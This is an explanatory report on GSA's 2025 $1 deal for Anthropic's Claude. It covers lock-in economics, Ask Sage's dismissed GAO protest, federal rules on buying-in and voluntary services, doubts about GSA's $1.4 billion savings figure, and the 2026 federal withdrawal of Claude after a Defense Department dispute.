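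The plan that former employees described to ProPublica closely matched the economic theory. They said a Microsoft vice-president asked staff to forecast which Defense Department customers would start paying for G5 when the free period ended. One former sales leader said "it was explicit that this was the end game". Microsoft also expected the upgrades to increase paid use of Azure, its cloud platform. Its salespeople advised agencies to save money by dropping competitors' security products.

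The plan seems to have worked very well. Every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, paid for G5 when it renewed in 2022 and 2023, according to the former salespeople. Many civilian agencies did too. Executives at two rival security companies, Trellix and Proofpoint, said they had lost federal business as a result.

Microsoft rejected this account of its motives. Steve Faehl, the security leader for its federal business, said the company's "sole goal during this period" was to meet an urgent request from the administration. He said there was no guarantee that agencies would buy the licences, that they were free to use other suppliers, and that they kept the upgrades because the products performed well. Microsoft called the sales forecasts a routine part of business. The Defense Department said it had tested several suppliers' products but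 declined to say which.

ProPublica interviewed eight former Microsoft employees involved in the offer. Most spoke anonymously, and Karan Sondhi, who gave his name, had since joined Trellix, so he had a reason to be critical. Still, their accounts are much more direct evidence of Microsoft's intention than anything available about Anthropic's. ProPublica's evidence doesn't show whether the agencies paid to keep the product because they liked it or because they couldn't face removing it.

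In a later article about AI, ProPublica compared Microsoft's offer with the $1, 47-cent and 42-cent chatbots, and advised agencies to be "wary of freebies". Anthropic's $1 offer resembles Microsoft's in its pricing and free technical help, but Anthropic had much less power to keep a customer who wanted to leave. Agencies already ran Microsoft's office software when the company offered G5, and the upgrade placed security tools throughout their systems. Claude was new to most civilian offices, had several nearly free rivals, and was easier to stop using.

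### The case for an ordinary free trial

Free and nearly free introductory offers are common, and most people don't find them sinister. Farrell and Klemperer cite banks that offer gifts to people who open an account. In the simple version of their model, customers lose nothing overall.

Gehrig and Stenbacka found in *Introductory Offers in a Model of Strategic Competition* that companies made lower profits with both switching costs and introductory discounts than with neither, because the discounts made them compete so hard for new customers. They concluded that policy should promote introductory offers, not ban them. Their result applies where companies can charge new and existing customers different prices, which AI companies could do with government agencies.

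The argument is stronger for the government than for many other buyers. In some markets, early customers get the bargain and later ones pay for it. Here the same agency would usually get both the cheap year and the later bill, so taxpayers would at least receive the discount as compensation. Agencies that joined late did worse because they got fewer months at $1 and could face just as much trouble leaving.

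A year's trial at almost no cost is also a good way for an agency to find out whether Claude will help its staff, which it can't easily tell from a sales presentation. If it doesn't, the company bears most of the loss. Hale's description of the deals as low-risk makes sense on this view, especially for an agency that followed GSA's advice to test a product on a small group first.

Horton objected that the AI companies weren't "eating the cost of integration", the work of connecting a tool to an agency's systems. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, replied that an agency would have to pay for any integration it needed even if it bought the licence at full price. She judged a deal by whether the agency got something it needed "for less than you were willing to pay for it". Her answer is reasonable for the first year, but it doesn't help an agency that spends heavily on integration because the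 licence is cheap and then can't afford the licence later.

Eve Lyon, a former federal procurement attorney, made a similar point about Microsoft's upgrades, which she said were "not like a free sample at Costco". Unlike a shopper who eats a sample and walks away, an agency that has reorganised its IT around a product has to pay to undo the work. There is also a legal question about whether the government may accept such a low price, since federal purchasing rules contain a warning about companies that bid below cost and recover the money later.

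The strongest reason to doubt that the dollar offer was an ordinary free trial is that Anthropic didn't commit to a later price. In Farrell and Klemperer's model, the problem arises when a seller can't or doesn't fix its later price at the start. Companies offering consumer trials usually state what the subscription will cost when the trial ends. Agencies could look up Anthropic's list prices, but those could change, and large customers often negotiate their own. In August 2026, with the deals due to expire the following month, FedScoop found that Carahsoft's page for Claude gave only the date when access would end, while its page for OpenAI had some information on renewal pricing, which would depend on the number of users.

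## Was the government allowed to buy at that price?

The government was probably allowed to buy at $1. The only formal challenge came from Ask Sage, a competitor, which protested three days after the announcement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) dismissed the case without considering whether the price was lawful. Federal law generally lets agencies accept prices below cost and, with the right paperwork, even free services. GSA's position was weaker under a rule about companies that bid low so that they can overcharge later. The rule doesn't forbid a price like $1, but it advises the government to settle later prices at the start, and GSA apparently didn't.

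### The protest

Ask Sage is a small business in Bentonville, Virginia, that sells generative AI tools to organisations. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, is a former chief software officer of the Air Force. The company had a commercial interest in stopping the $1 offer. It had sold its own products through Carahsoft's Schedule contract since September 2024, and agencies could now order Claude for $1 from the same contract. That interest doesn't make its complaints wrong, since only companies with money at stake can bring this kind of case.

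On 15 August 2025 Ask Sage filed separate protests over Claude and ChatGPT with GAO, which works for Congress and hears companies' complaints that an agency broke the law in awarding a contract. After GSA announced Google's 47-cent price on 21 August, Ask Sage filed a third protest on the same basic grounds, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement*.

Chaillan first objected to the price, arguing that the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) requires the government to pay commercial prices for commercial products, based on a catalogue or the market. He accepted that agencies could negotiate volume discounts, but told Washington Technology, in *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic*, that he didn't know how these deals "got past legal reviews at GSA". He was right that $1 was far below the market price. Commercial AI platforms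 typically cost $20 to $35 per user per month, according to Bell (2025), in *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*. But it is much less clear that the law forbids the government from paying too little.

Ask Sage also said the deal bypassed competition rules and would make future competition harder. GSA had held no competition, but it made similar deals with Anthropic's main rivals, so Anthropic didn't get the market to itself. Smaller companies like Ask Sage had the most to lose, because they may not have been able to afford a year of sales at $1.

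The protest warned of "an impermissible vendor lock-in scenario", and Chaillan complained that nobody knew what agencies would pay after the first year. GSA had indeed announced no price beyond that year, but lock-in was still only a prediction.

Another complaint was that GSA had used Carahsoft, a large reseller, when OneGov was supposed to favour direct deals with software makers. This was accurate, but OneGov is a purchasing strategy, not a law. The company that made the complaint also sold through Carahsoft.

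### The security claims

Ask Sage's claims about security were only partly right. The table checks them against what Anthropic and Carahsoft said about the two products.

| Ask Sage's claim | Claude Enterprise | Claude for Government |
|---|---|---|
| It has no FedRAMP authorisation | True, and still true in October 2026 | False. It had authorisation at the High level |
| It can't handle controlled unclassified information | Probably true in August 2025. An outside assessor later found it suitable | False, according to Carahsoft's guide |
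| It doesn't meet export-control rules for military data | Apparently true | Apparently true |

Chaillan said the $1 products were commercial versions that had not gone through FedRAMP, and he accused GSA of making them look like federal versions. He was wrong about half of Anthropic's offer, because Claude for Government was a federal version. He also said agencies would have to pay regular fees to reach the secure models, which was true for programming access but not for the Claude for Government application.

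The mistake may have come from discussing the OpenAI and Anthropic deals together. OpenAI had no listing on the FedRAMP marketplace at the time, and Washington Technology quoted the protest on ChatGPT's lack of authorisation. GAO summarised the ChatGPT case as a general claim that the product didn't meet federal security requirements, but mentioned only export controls in its summary of the Claude case. Ask Sage may therefore have made a narrower and more accurate claim about Claude in its formal protest than Chaillan made to the press.

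The export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, restrict who can receive technical information about weapons and other military equipment. In 2026 Anthropic told customers to process such data only through Amazon's platform, so Ask Sage seems to have been right about both products. Ask Sage argued that this restriction effectively excluded the Defense Department. But GSA had aimed the offer at civilian agencies, which could use Claude for work that didn't involve such data.

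### GAO's decision

GSA asked GAO to dismiss the protest without examining any of these claims. GAO did so on 18 December 2025, in decision B-423827, more than three weeks after the original due date.

GAO first considered whether it had the power to hear the protest. Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, it reviews alleged violations in the award of a contract or in the documents inviting bids. It generally treats changes to an existing contract as contract administration, which it leaves to the agency and the contractor. GSA had added the dollar offer by revising the price list in Carahsoft's existing contract, rather than by awarding a new one. Ask Sage conceded that it wanted to undo this change, and its protest had asked for the "immediate termination" of the part of the contract that covered the $1 licence.

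After GSA asked for the dismissal, Ask Sage tried to use an exception under which GAO will review a contract change if a company alleges that the change goes beyond the scope of the original contract. Without that exception, an agency could avoid competition by, for example, adding office furniture to a software contract. Ask Sage said the $1 deal was a "material" expansion of what Carahsoft's contract covered.

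GAO never decided whether the government was allowed to buy at that price, because it found that Ask Sage had no right to protest. Only an "interested party" can protest, meaning an actual or prospective bidder whose direct economic interest is at stake. Ask Sage was not a bidder for Carahsoft's contract. It was a supplier to Carahsoft, because its products were listed in that contract. Ask Sage replied that Claude was listed there too, which put it "in the same competitive channel" as Anthropic. GAO accepted that the low price might hurt Ask Sage's sales, but held that a supplier's interest isn't direct enough, as it had in a 2019 case, *Team Wendy*.

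GAO therefore didn't rule on the $1 price, the risk of lock-in or the security claims. It dismissed the ChatGPT protest the same day in decision B-423826, for the same reasons and in almost the same words. Chaillan said Ask Sage was "disheartened" and accused the government of using "exploitative loopholes", according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts*.

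The argument about scope would probably have failed anyway. Carahsoft's contract already included Claude, and a lower price doesn't change what the contractor supplies. But Chaillan had a valid concern about the wider effect. Under GAO's reasoning, GSA can set a government-wide price for one company's product inside a reseller's contract, and none of the other companies that sell through that contract can protest.

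### The rule on buying-in

Neither GAO nor Washington Technology lists buying-in among Ask Sage's arguments, although the FAR's rule on it is closer to the company's complaint than the rules on commercial pricing. Under the FAR's *3.501-1 Definition* (2026), a company is buying in when it makes an offer below its expected costs and expects to do one of two things:

- increase the amount of the contract after winning it, for example through unnecessary or overpriced changes
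- win follow-on contracts at "artificially high prices" that recover its losses.

The same definition applied in August 2025. On 11 September that year, the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which writes the FAR, posted a rewritten Part 3, where the rule appears (*FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text*, 2025). A line-by-line comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring shows only trivial edits to the buying-in section. According to another firm, Schwabe, the Council said it had kept Part 3 "with minimal deletions". In June 2026 the Council proposed formal amendments to Part 3, but the main changes concern other subjects, such as how agencies handle companies' confidential bid information, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process*.

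The $1 offer was probably below cost, which is the first half of the definition. At an agency where many people used Claude, $1 couldn't have covered the cost of the computing power. But Carahsoft held the contract, not Anthropic, and if Anthropic supplied Claude to Carahsoft for nothing, Carahsoft might not have been selling below its own costs. The FAR's definition doesn't mention resellers, but the rule would accomplish little if a company could avoid it by selling through one.

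The second half is harder to establish. Anthropic probably hoped the offer would lead to paid contracts, but its ordinary commercial price wouldn't be artificially high. A critic would need evidence that Anthropic expected to charge agencies more than the market price because they couldn't easily leave. No such evidence has become public, and a 40% discount on usage replaced the dollar offer.

Even if Anthropic was buying in, GSA could still accept the offer. The contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract, would have to stop the company from recovering its losses through contract changes or follow-on contracts "subject to cost analysis". In a cost analysis, officials examine a seller's costs and profit. They rarely do this for commercial software because they can compare prices instead, so this duty would hardly have affected Claude.

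The part of the rule about future prices matters more here. The government "should minimize the opportunity for buying-in" by getting the seller to commit to prices for as much of the programme as practical. It can do this with a multiyear contract or with priced options, which let it buy more later at a price fixed in advance. For Claude, GSA could have asked for a set price per user in the second and third years.

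The best legal argument against the dollar offer draws on the Federal Acquisition Regulation's warning about low entry prices. FedScoop reported that Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law studies at George Washington University, pointed to this warning. She argued that early discounts can weaken the government's bargaining position once agencies depend on a product.

GSA could reply that the programme was a one-year trial, which the dollar covered in full, and that no agency had to continue afterwards. It could add that AI products change quickly, so a price fixed in 2025 might have been a bad one by 2027. The rule allows for this, because it only says what the government "should" do where practical. GSA's case is probably good enough to make the deal lawful, but it doesn't explain why GSA announced no maximum price for later years. A maximum would have protected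 agencies from an increase and still let them benefit if prices fell.

### Rulings on prices below cost

Ask Sage argued that $1 was an unreasonable price because it was so low. The FAR requires agencies to find that a price is fair and reasonable, but GAO has repeatedly said that this requirement is mainly a check on prices that are too high.

A recent example is GAO's *Mustang Survival Manufacturing, Inc* (2026), about 998 escape suits for the Navy's submarine crews. Mustang bid $3,875 per suit and lost to RFD Beaufort, which bid $3,706, about 20% less than the Navy paid under its previous contract. Mustang complained that the Navy hadn't looked into why the winning price was so low.

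GAO rejected the complaint. It said that an agency making a fixed-price purchase may examine whether a price is unrealistically low only if it has told bidders that it will, and is otherwise "neither required nor permitted" to do so. GAO relied on decisions from 2018 and 2021, so it was already taking this approach when GSA agreed to the dollar offer. It also saw nothing in the rewritten part of the FAR on negotiated contracts that would have changed its analysis.

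GAO has taken the same view of much larger gaps. One company won an Air Force contract with a price of $159 million, more than $120 million below a rival's. GAO dismissed the rival's protest and called below-cost pricing a business decision, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The reason, according to PubKGroup's summary of another case, is that the contractor bears the risk of loss on a fixed-price contract. GAO also rejected a complaint about an "unreasonably low" price on a Department of Veterans Affairs contract.

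This reasoning fits the dollar offer well, because if an agency's staff used Claude heavily, the seller, not taxpayers, bore the extra cost. The cases aren't an exact match, since they involved companies bidding against each other, while GSA agreed on a price with a single reseller.

Another difference helps Ask Sage. The Navy knew what a second order would cost before it chose the cheaper supplier, because the contract included an option to buy up to the same number of suits again and both bidders had to price it. Agencies that ordered Claude for $1 had no comparable published price for a second year.

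### The ban on voluntary services

The Antideficiency Act is meant to stop federal officials from committing money that Congress hasn't provided. It also restricts unpaid help, under a provision listed in the U.S. Code (2010) as a "limitation on voluntary services". Officials may not accept voluntary services except in emergencies involving human life or property, according to the text quoted in a GAO decision excerpted on Wifcon, a website about federal contracting.

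Someone who worked for nothing might later demand payment, so GAO distinguishes voluntary services from "gratuitous" ones, where a written record states that the provider doesn't expect to be paid. Agencies may generally accept gratuitous services. An older ruling published by GAO makes a similar distinction and says that services under a formal contract are not voluntary.

Companies can rely on this too. National Conference Services offered to plan agencies' conferences for free and earn its money by charging exhibitors, sponsors and attendees. GAO's *No-Cost Contracts for Event Planning Services* (2007) concluded that such a contract was valid and didn't break the ban, because the agency would owe nothing.

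GSA had faced this question before, over a plan to use property brokers at no cost to the agency. GAO found that the plan did not violate the ban on voluntary services. It also found no conflict with a related rule that stops agencies from adding to the budgets Congress gives them, because GSA would receive services from the brokers, not money.

The dollar offer looks easier to defend than either of these arrangements. Agencies paid for Claude under a written contract that set the price, so Anthropic had no unpaid balance to claim later. Anthropic's technical support was part of the same package. Microsoft's free year of Copilot is less clear-cut, since agencies paid nothing extra for it, but a written agreement that no payment was due would solve the problem.

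The ban is about claims for payment, and hoping for a future sale doesn't give a company a claim. An agency could stop using Claude at the end of the term and owe nothing. That would be true even if, as a critic could say, the $1 was a token payment for a gift. The conference planner earned its money from exhibitors and other outsiders, whereas Anthropic would have to recover its losses on government users largely from the government, but that difference doesn't give Anthropic a claim either.

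Usage charges could have caused more trouble. If an agency's quote didn't say whether the $1 covered token usage for Claude Enterprise, its staff could in theory have run up a bill that the agency hadn't set money aside for, which is the kind of spending the Act is mainly meant to prevent.

### Who else could have challenged the offer

Only a company that could bid for such a contract itself, such as a rival reseller, could have challenged the scope of Carahsoft's contract. It would have had to meet GAO's strict filing deadlines and show that a price cut had changed what the contract covered. It would also have had little to gain, since even if it won, it might only have been able to compete to sell Claude for $1. OpenAI and Google sold their own cheap chatbots through Carahsoft, so they were suppliers like Ask Sage and had no reason to challenge this kind of deal.

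A company could have protested a particular agency's order instead. But agencies can generally make very small purchases without seeking competing offers, and a protester would have had few grounds for challenging a $1 order.

The Court of Federal Claims also hears bid protests. On 28 August 2025, while Ask Sage's case was pending, the appeals court above it ruled in *Percipient.ai v. United States* that only actual or prospective bidders can bring them there, so a supplier would have faced much the same obstacle. GSA's inspector general could have investigated, but inspectors general make recommendations and can't cancel contracts. In practice, that left GSA's own contracting officers to apply the buying-in rule, and GSA had already agreed to the price.

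## How much was Claude used, and did the offer save money?

Government use of Claude grew quickly while the $1 offer was open, but Anthropic hasn't published enough to show how many people used it, or how many of them got it through the offer. GSA says that discounted AI tools, including Claude, saved the government about $1.4 billion, but that figure relies on list prices and almost certainly overstates what agencies would have spent. The offer probably saved money for agencies that would otherwise have paid for Claude.

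### Anthropic's figures

When Anthropic announced the 40% discount on 27 October 2026, it said that about 500 federal, state and local government organisations were using Claude. Weekly users of Claude for Government had risen about eightfold since February, and usage across federal civilian agencies had risen about 20-fold in a year.

Anthropic gave no starting level for either kind of growth, so an eightfold rise could mean going from 500 people to 4,000, or from 20,000 to 160,000. OpenAI was a little more open. Its spokesperson claimed over 1 million users across federal, state and local governments, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026).

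February was also an unusual month in which to measure use. Some agencies were still setting Claude up, and on 27 February President Trump ordered the government to stop using it. Anthropic didn't say which part of the month its count covered.

Anthropic also did not define "usage". If it counted tokens, programmers could account for much of the 20-fold rise, because a coding tool that reads and rewrites whole files processes far more text than a chatbot answering a few questions. Anthropic had added Claude Code to Claude for Government in July.

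The $1 price can't fully explain the growth, since it was already $1 in February. Agencies finishing their security reviews, Claude's return to the Schedule in April and the new tools probably all contributed. The low price may still be why some agencies signed up.

The count of 500 organisations is even less useful for judging the dollar offer, because most of them probably didn't get Claude through it. State and local governments weren't eligible, and federal agencies could also get Claude through Amazon or Google. In May 2026 Birgit Smeltzer, the director of GSA's Office of IT Products, said that agencies had placed "more than 120 orders" for all of OneGov's AI products combined, according to GovExec's *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says* (2026). Even if all those orders had been for Claude, they would equal only about a quarter of the 500. The comparison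 is rough, because one order can cover a department with many bureaus, and agencies could keep ordering until the end of October.

### Named deployments

Agencies' AI inventories are the best independent evidence of which agencies used Claude. For 2025, 56 agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI of all kinds, up from 1,757 the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop reviewed 20 agencies' disclosures and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic's tools.

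FedScoop called this "almost certainly an undercount", partly because the inventories exclude most research. They also count projects rather than people, so a chatbot for a whole department and a small team's experiment can each take up one line.

The table lists the federal deployments about which the most is known, up to the order of February 2026.

| Organisation | What it used Claude for | How far it had got | Was it the dollar offer? |
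|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Health and Human Services | General chat | Open to all staff since late 2025 | Possibly. The department didn't name the contract |
| Brookhaven National Laboratory | General chat | Approved, but not yet open to staff | Very likely |
| International Trade Administration (Commerce Department) | Analytical reports, charts and documentation | In its 2025 inventory | Possibly. It used Claude for Government |
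| Office of Personnel Management | Drafting | Early testing | Unknown |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Coding, among other tasks | Pilot | Unknown |
| Customs and Border Protection | Summarising documents and generating content | In its 2025 inventory, with Anthropic as one of several suppliers | Unknown |
| State Department | StateChat, the department's in-house chatbot | In use | Probably not |

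The State Department's case shows why not every agency that used Claude can be counted as a customer of the $1 offer. StateChat, the department's own application, would have needed API access to Claude, which the offer almost certainly didn't include. Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reports that the department moved StateChat to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after the president's order.

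Several of these projects were small or unfinished six months after the offer opened. The personnel office told FedScoop that it was "still in the initial steps of implementing the tool" and that losing Claude shouldn't affect its work. FedScoop described the Idaho laboratory's use as a pilot. The health department was the main exception. It opened Claude to every employee, though that doesn't show how many used it.

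Smeltzer named the health department, Veterans Affairs, Transportation and State among the agencies that had taken up OneGov's AI offers. GovExec's report of her remarks doesn't specify which products each department ordered, so some may have ordered only ChatGPT or Gemini.

### Congress and the courts

It is unclear whether the House, the Senate or the courts took up the offer, although GSA (2025) opened it to all three branches of government. Neither Anthropic's count of customers nor GSA's count of orders is broken down by branch, and the AI inventories cover only executive agencies.

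Congress and the courts employ far fewer people than the executive branch, so their decisions would hardly change the overall numbers. Those decisions are more useful for judging whether the offer's availability to all three branches, its main difference from OpenAI's, had any practical effect.

### Measured results

In October 2026, Anthropic published several examples of government work with Claude. Some, including the three below, give numbers that allow a limited comparison with the old way of working.

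Utah gave Claude Code to 34 developers in 10 state agencies for four weeks. 80% had it working within 30 minutes, and 71% reported at the end that they had saved at least 20 hours, which is at least an eighth of the working time for someone on a 40-hour week. However, the developers estimated the savings themselves, and Anthropic didn't mention a comparison group or say whether the developers finished more work.

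In another state, an IT developer moved nearly 900 API methods (functions that other programs can call) to a new framework in two days. The state had expected the project to take a month. Software estimates are often wrong, but a bad estimate probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The third example is federal. In about two days, a security team used Claude Mythos, a more powerful model, to find and fix a flaw that human testers had missed a month earlier. The flaw would have let an attacker take over an important system. The result is impressive, but a single success doesn't show how often Claude misses flaws that people would catch.

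None of these results seems to have come from the $1 offer. Two are from state governments, which weren't eligible for the $1 price, and the offer limited federal agencies to the Haiku and Sonnet models. The results are better evidence of what Claude can do for a government than of what agencies gained from the offer. The most common use under the offer was probably ordinary chat, for which Anthropic's announcement gave no measured results.

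### GSA's $1.4 billion

GSA's estimate of OneGov's savings grew quickly in 2026. MeriTalk's *GSA Says OneGov Is Saving Hundreds of Millions* reports that GSA officials had earlier put the total at $800 million and said it came largely from cost avoidance, meaning that agencies avoided spending they would otherwise have had to make. Their budgets didn't necessarily fall as a result.

| 2026 | Savings from all OneGov deals | Savings from AI deals | People with access to the AI tools |
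|---|---|---|---|
| April | $1.1 billion | Not given | Not given |
| May | $1.15 billion | Not given | 3.4 million |
| August | $1.62 billion | $1.4 billion | Not given |
| September | $1.68 billion | $1.4 billion | 3.5 million |

The AI figure covers all the cheap chatbots and assistants, not only Claude, and GSA gave no separate amount for each company when it published the September numbers. (Anthropic's estimate that the later 40% discount would save $1 billion is a different figure.)

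$1.4 billion divided among 3.5 million people is $400 each, which is close to the ordinary price of a one-year chatbot subscription, about $240 to $420. GSA would get about the same total if it assumed that everyone with access would otherwise have had a full-price subscription. It may have reached the figure differently, for example by counting fewer people but several products for each.

GSA called the 3.5 million federal employees, but the government has only about two million civilian employees outside the Postal Service. GSA must have included other groups, such as military personnel, or counted some people more than once because their agencies had ordered several chatbots.

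Smeltzer described the earlier figure of 3.4 million as "availability", and people often don't use software that their employer provides. GovExec reported that only several thousand federal employees had used USAi, GSA's own free site for trying AI models, in the nine months after it opened. Agencies had to join USAi before their staff could use it, so the OneGov tools may well have had more users.

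### How GSA calculated the savings

GSA explained its method in a statement quoted in Washington Technology's *GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov* (2026). It takes the commercial list price, subtracts the price the agency paid, and multiplies the difference by the quantity:

saving = (list price − price paid) × quantity

GSA gets the prices and quantities from sales data that contractors report, and matches each purchase to a catalogue of OneGov discounts. When it has no data on a sale, it adds the savings that vendors report. GSA calls the result "estimated cost avoidance".

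This formula works reasonably well for ordinary software discounts. If an agency buys 1,000 licences at $30 instead of $100, the formula gives a saving of $70,000. The agency chose to pay for 1,000 licences, so it probably wanted most of them.

GSA's savings formula works badly for a chatbot at $1 per agency, because the quantity on each order is one. Claude for Government had a list price of $60 per person per month in 2026, or $720 a year. If GSA applied the formula literally, the calculated savings would be $719 for an agency of any size, and only about $86,000 for 120 such orders.

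To reach $1.4 billion, GSA must have multiplied by a number of people or accounts instead. It hasn't explained how it chose that number for the AI deals. The vendors are a likely source, since a $1 order needn't record how many people will use the product. They also benefit from a high figure, because it makes their discounts look more generous.

In Washington Technology's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (2026), Smeltzer argued that GSA's total might be too low because some agencies may have used OneGov prices to get better terms in their own contracts, which GSA's data would miss. That could well have happened. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, for example, negotiated technology discounts beyond OneGov's. But these savings would have to be enormous to offset the error of treating everyone with access as a customer who would have paid full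 price.

### Has anyone audited the figure?

The *Fiscal Year 2026 Audit Plan* of GSA's inspector general, who investigates the agency independently, included an audit of whether GSA had set measurable targets for OneGov and "accurately calculates reported savings estimates". No result seems to have come out by early November 2026. The inspector general's list of audit reports up to 10 November includes nothing on OneGov, nor does an earlier list going back to mid-May.

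But the inspector general has found problems with the data behind GSA's method. *Assessment of GSA’s Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) found that more than 72% of the sales data contractors reported under the Schedule's transactional reporting programme was unusable in August 2025. A year later, the office found wrong manufacturer names and part numbers in both the sales data and GSA's online catalogue, including several versions for the same product. These errors make it harder to match a purchase to the right discount.

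Neither finding was about OneGov, and bad data could make GSA's total too low as easily as too high. An older case resembles the AI claim more closely. GSA reported that its software "bots", which automate routine office tasks, were freeing up more than 240,000 hours of work a year. The inspector general concluded in 2023 that the figure was inaccurate and unreliable, because GSA hadn't checked the hours with the people who used the bots. GSA also hadn't tracked what the bots cost, so it couldn't tell whether they saved money.

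### What an agency would really have saved

The saving depends on what an agency would have bought without the offer. Suppose an agency gives 10,000 people access to Claude for Government for a year. At the list price of $720 each, those seats would cost $7.2 million, so a calculation based on seats gives a saving of almost exactly that amount.

If the agency would otherwise have bought only 2,000 seats at that price, for the staff who needed Claude most, it would have spent $1.44 million. The offer would then have saved it at most that amount, a fifth of the headline figure. If the agency had also negotiated a 40% discount, like the one GSA obtained in October 2026, it would have spent $864,000, or 12% of the headline figure.

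The other 8,000 people may still have benefited. An agency might think Claude is worth $100 a year to an occasional user but refuse to pay $720. Giving those 8,000 people access would then be worth $800,000 to the agency. This is an advantage of the low price, but it isn't money saved, and it's much less than the $5.76 million their access would cost at list price.

No public data shows how many seats agencies would have bought. Few large organisations would pay full price to give every employee a new tool before knowing who would use it, so the example of 2,000 seats is probably more realistic than the one of 10,000. An agency like the health department, which wanted Claude for its entire workforce, might have bought seats for a larger share of its employees.

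### The costs the dollar left out

An agency that bought Claude for $1 also had to spend money to use it. It had to handle the security review and the order paperwork, write rules for what staff could enter into Claude, answer their questions, and give them working time to learn to use it. Connecting Claude to the agency's own records was optional and could cost much more. Anthropic's technical support would have covered part of this work.

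In October 2026, GSA was turning USAi into a paid service in which it would handle acquisition and testing for other agencies, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026). Agencies that ordered Claude for $1 had to do most of this work themselves.

Some of these costs would also have arisen at full price, so only the extra costs reduce the saving. The next table continues the example of 10,000 people, with invented but plausible costs of a fixed $300,000 for security approval and integration, plus $60 per person for one hour of training.

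| What the agency would have bought at list price | Saved on licences | Extra costs because of the offer | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 seats | $7.2 million | None | $7.2 million |
| 2,000 seats | $1.44 million | $480,000 to train 8,000 more people | $960,000 |
| Nothing | None | $900,000 for approval, integration and training | A loss of $900,000 |

Applying GSA's method to seats would give a saving of $7.2 million in all three cases. But the agency in the last row saved nothing, because it took on a project it wouldn't otherwise have started.

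That agency could still have made a good decision. At $60 an hour, Claude would need to save 15,000 hours of work to cover the $900,000, or an hour and a half per employee over the year. That seems easy if everyone uses it. If only 2,000 people do, each has to save seven and a half hours, which is still small compared with what Utah's developers reported. But the agency would pay the same salaries either way, so it would gain only if its staff spent the saved hours on something useful.

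## Why was Claude withdrawn from government buyers in 2026, and how did it return?

GSA withdrew Claude on 27 February 2026 because President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Trump was siding with the Defense Department in a contract dispute, unrelated to the $1 offer, over military uses of Claude. A federal judge in California blocked the order a month later, and GSA restored Claude on 3 April. The Defense Department has kept a separate ban, which a different court upheld in September.

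### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic had always limited how the Defense Department could use Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, and the department moved to the Claude Gov models in March 2025. Anthropic's rules for this work were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026, for example, they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a human decision.

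The department doesn't seem to have objected to the limits at first. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's lawsuit, noted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while both limits were in force. The department also signed the agreement worth up to $200 million.

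The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, so a promise to obey the law wouldn't be enough. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, the company thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to do the job safely, and that a mistake could be very serious. Anthropic said the department hadn't accepted its offer of joint research to make such systems more reliable.

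Anthropic might therefore have dropped its objection to autonomous weapons once the models improved. The objection to surveillance was more lasting, because a more capable model would make mass surveillance easier.

### Why the department rejected a supplier's limits

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, thought the military should decide how to use its tools, within the law. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The department said it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, complained to reporters about a supplier that sold AI to the department and then wouldn't let it "do Department of War things".

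Michael's best practical argument came from a meeting on 4 December 2025, where he said Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. A commander in the middle of an operation would have good reason to dislike that. Lin saw the arrangement as an offer to relax the limits, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

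Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to another of the department's suppliers, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael didn't identify anything the company had done to stop it.

Hegseth exaggerated when he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, because the limits were only written terms. According to evidence the government didn't dispute, Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, and couldn't change or shut down a model once the department was running it. If the department broke the terms, Anthropic could presumably have complained, sued or declined to supply the next model, but it couldn't have stopped an operation.

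Still, the department could reasonably refuse a contract that it might want to break in a war. Anthropic and Lin both accepted that the department could choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

### The ultimatum and the president's order

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, the department would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency.

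Hegseth made a second threat that seemed inconsistent with the first. He said the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would mean declaring Anthropic essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted. Trump responded on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and directed every federal agency to "immediately cease" using its technology. He gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to phase it out.

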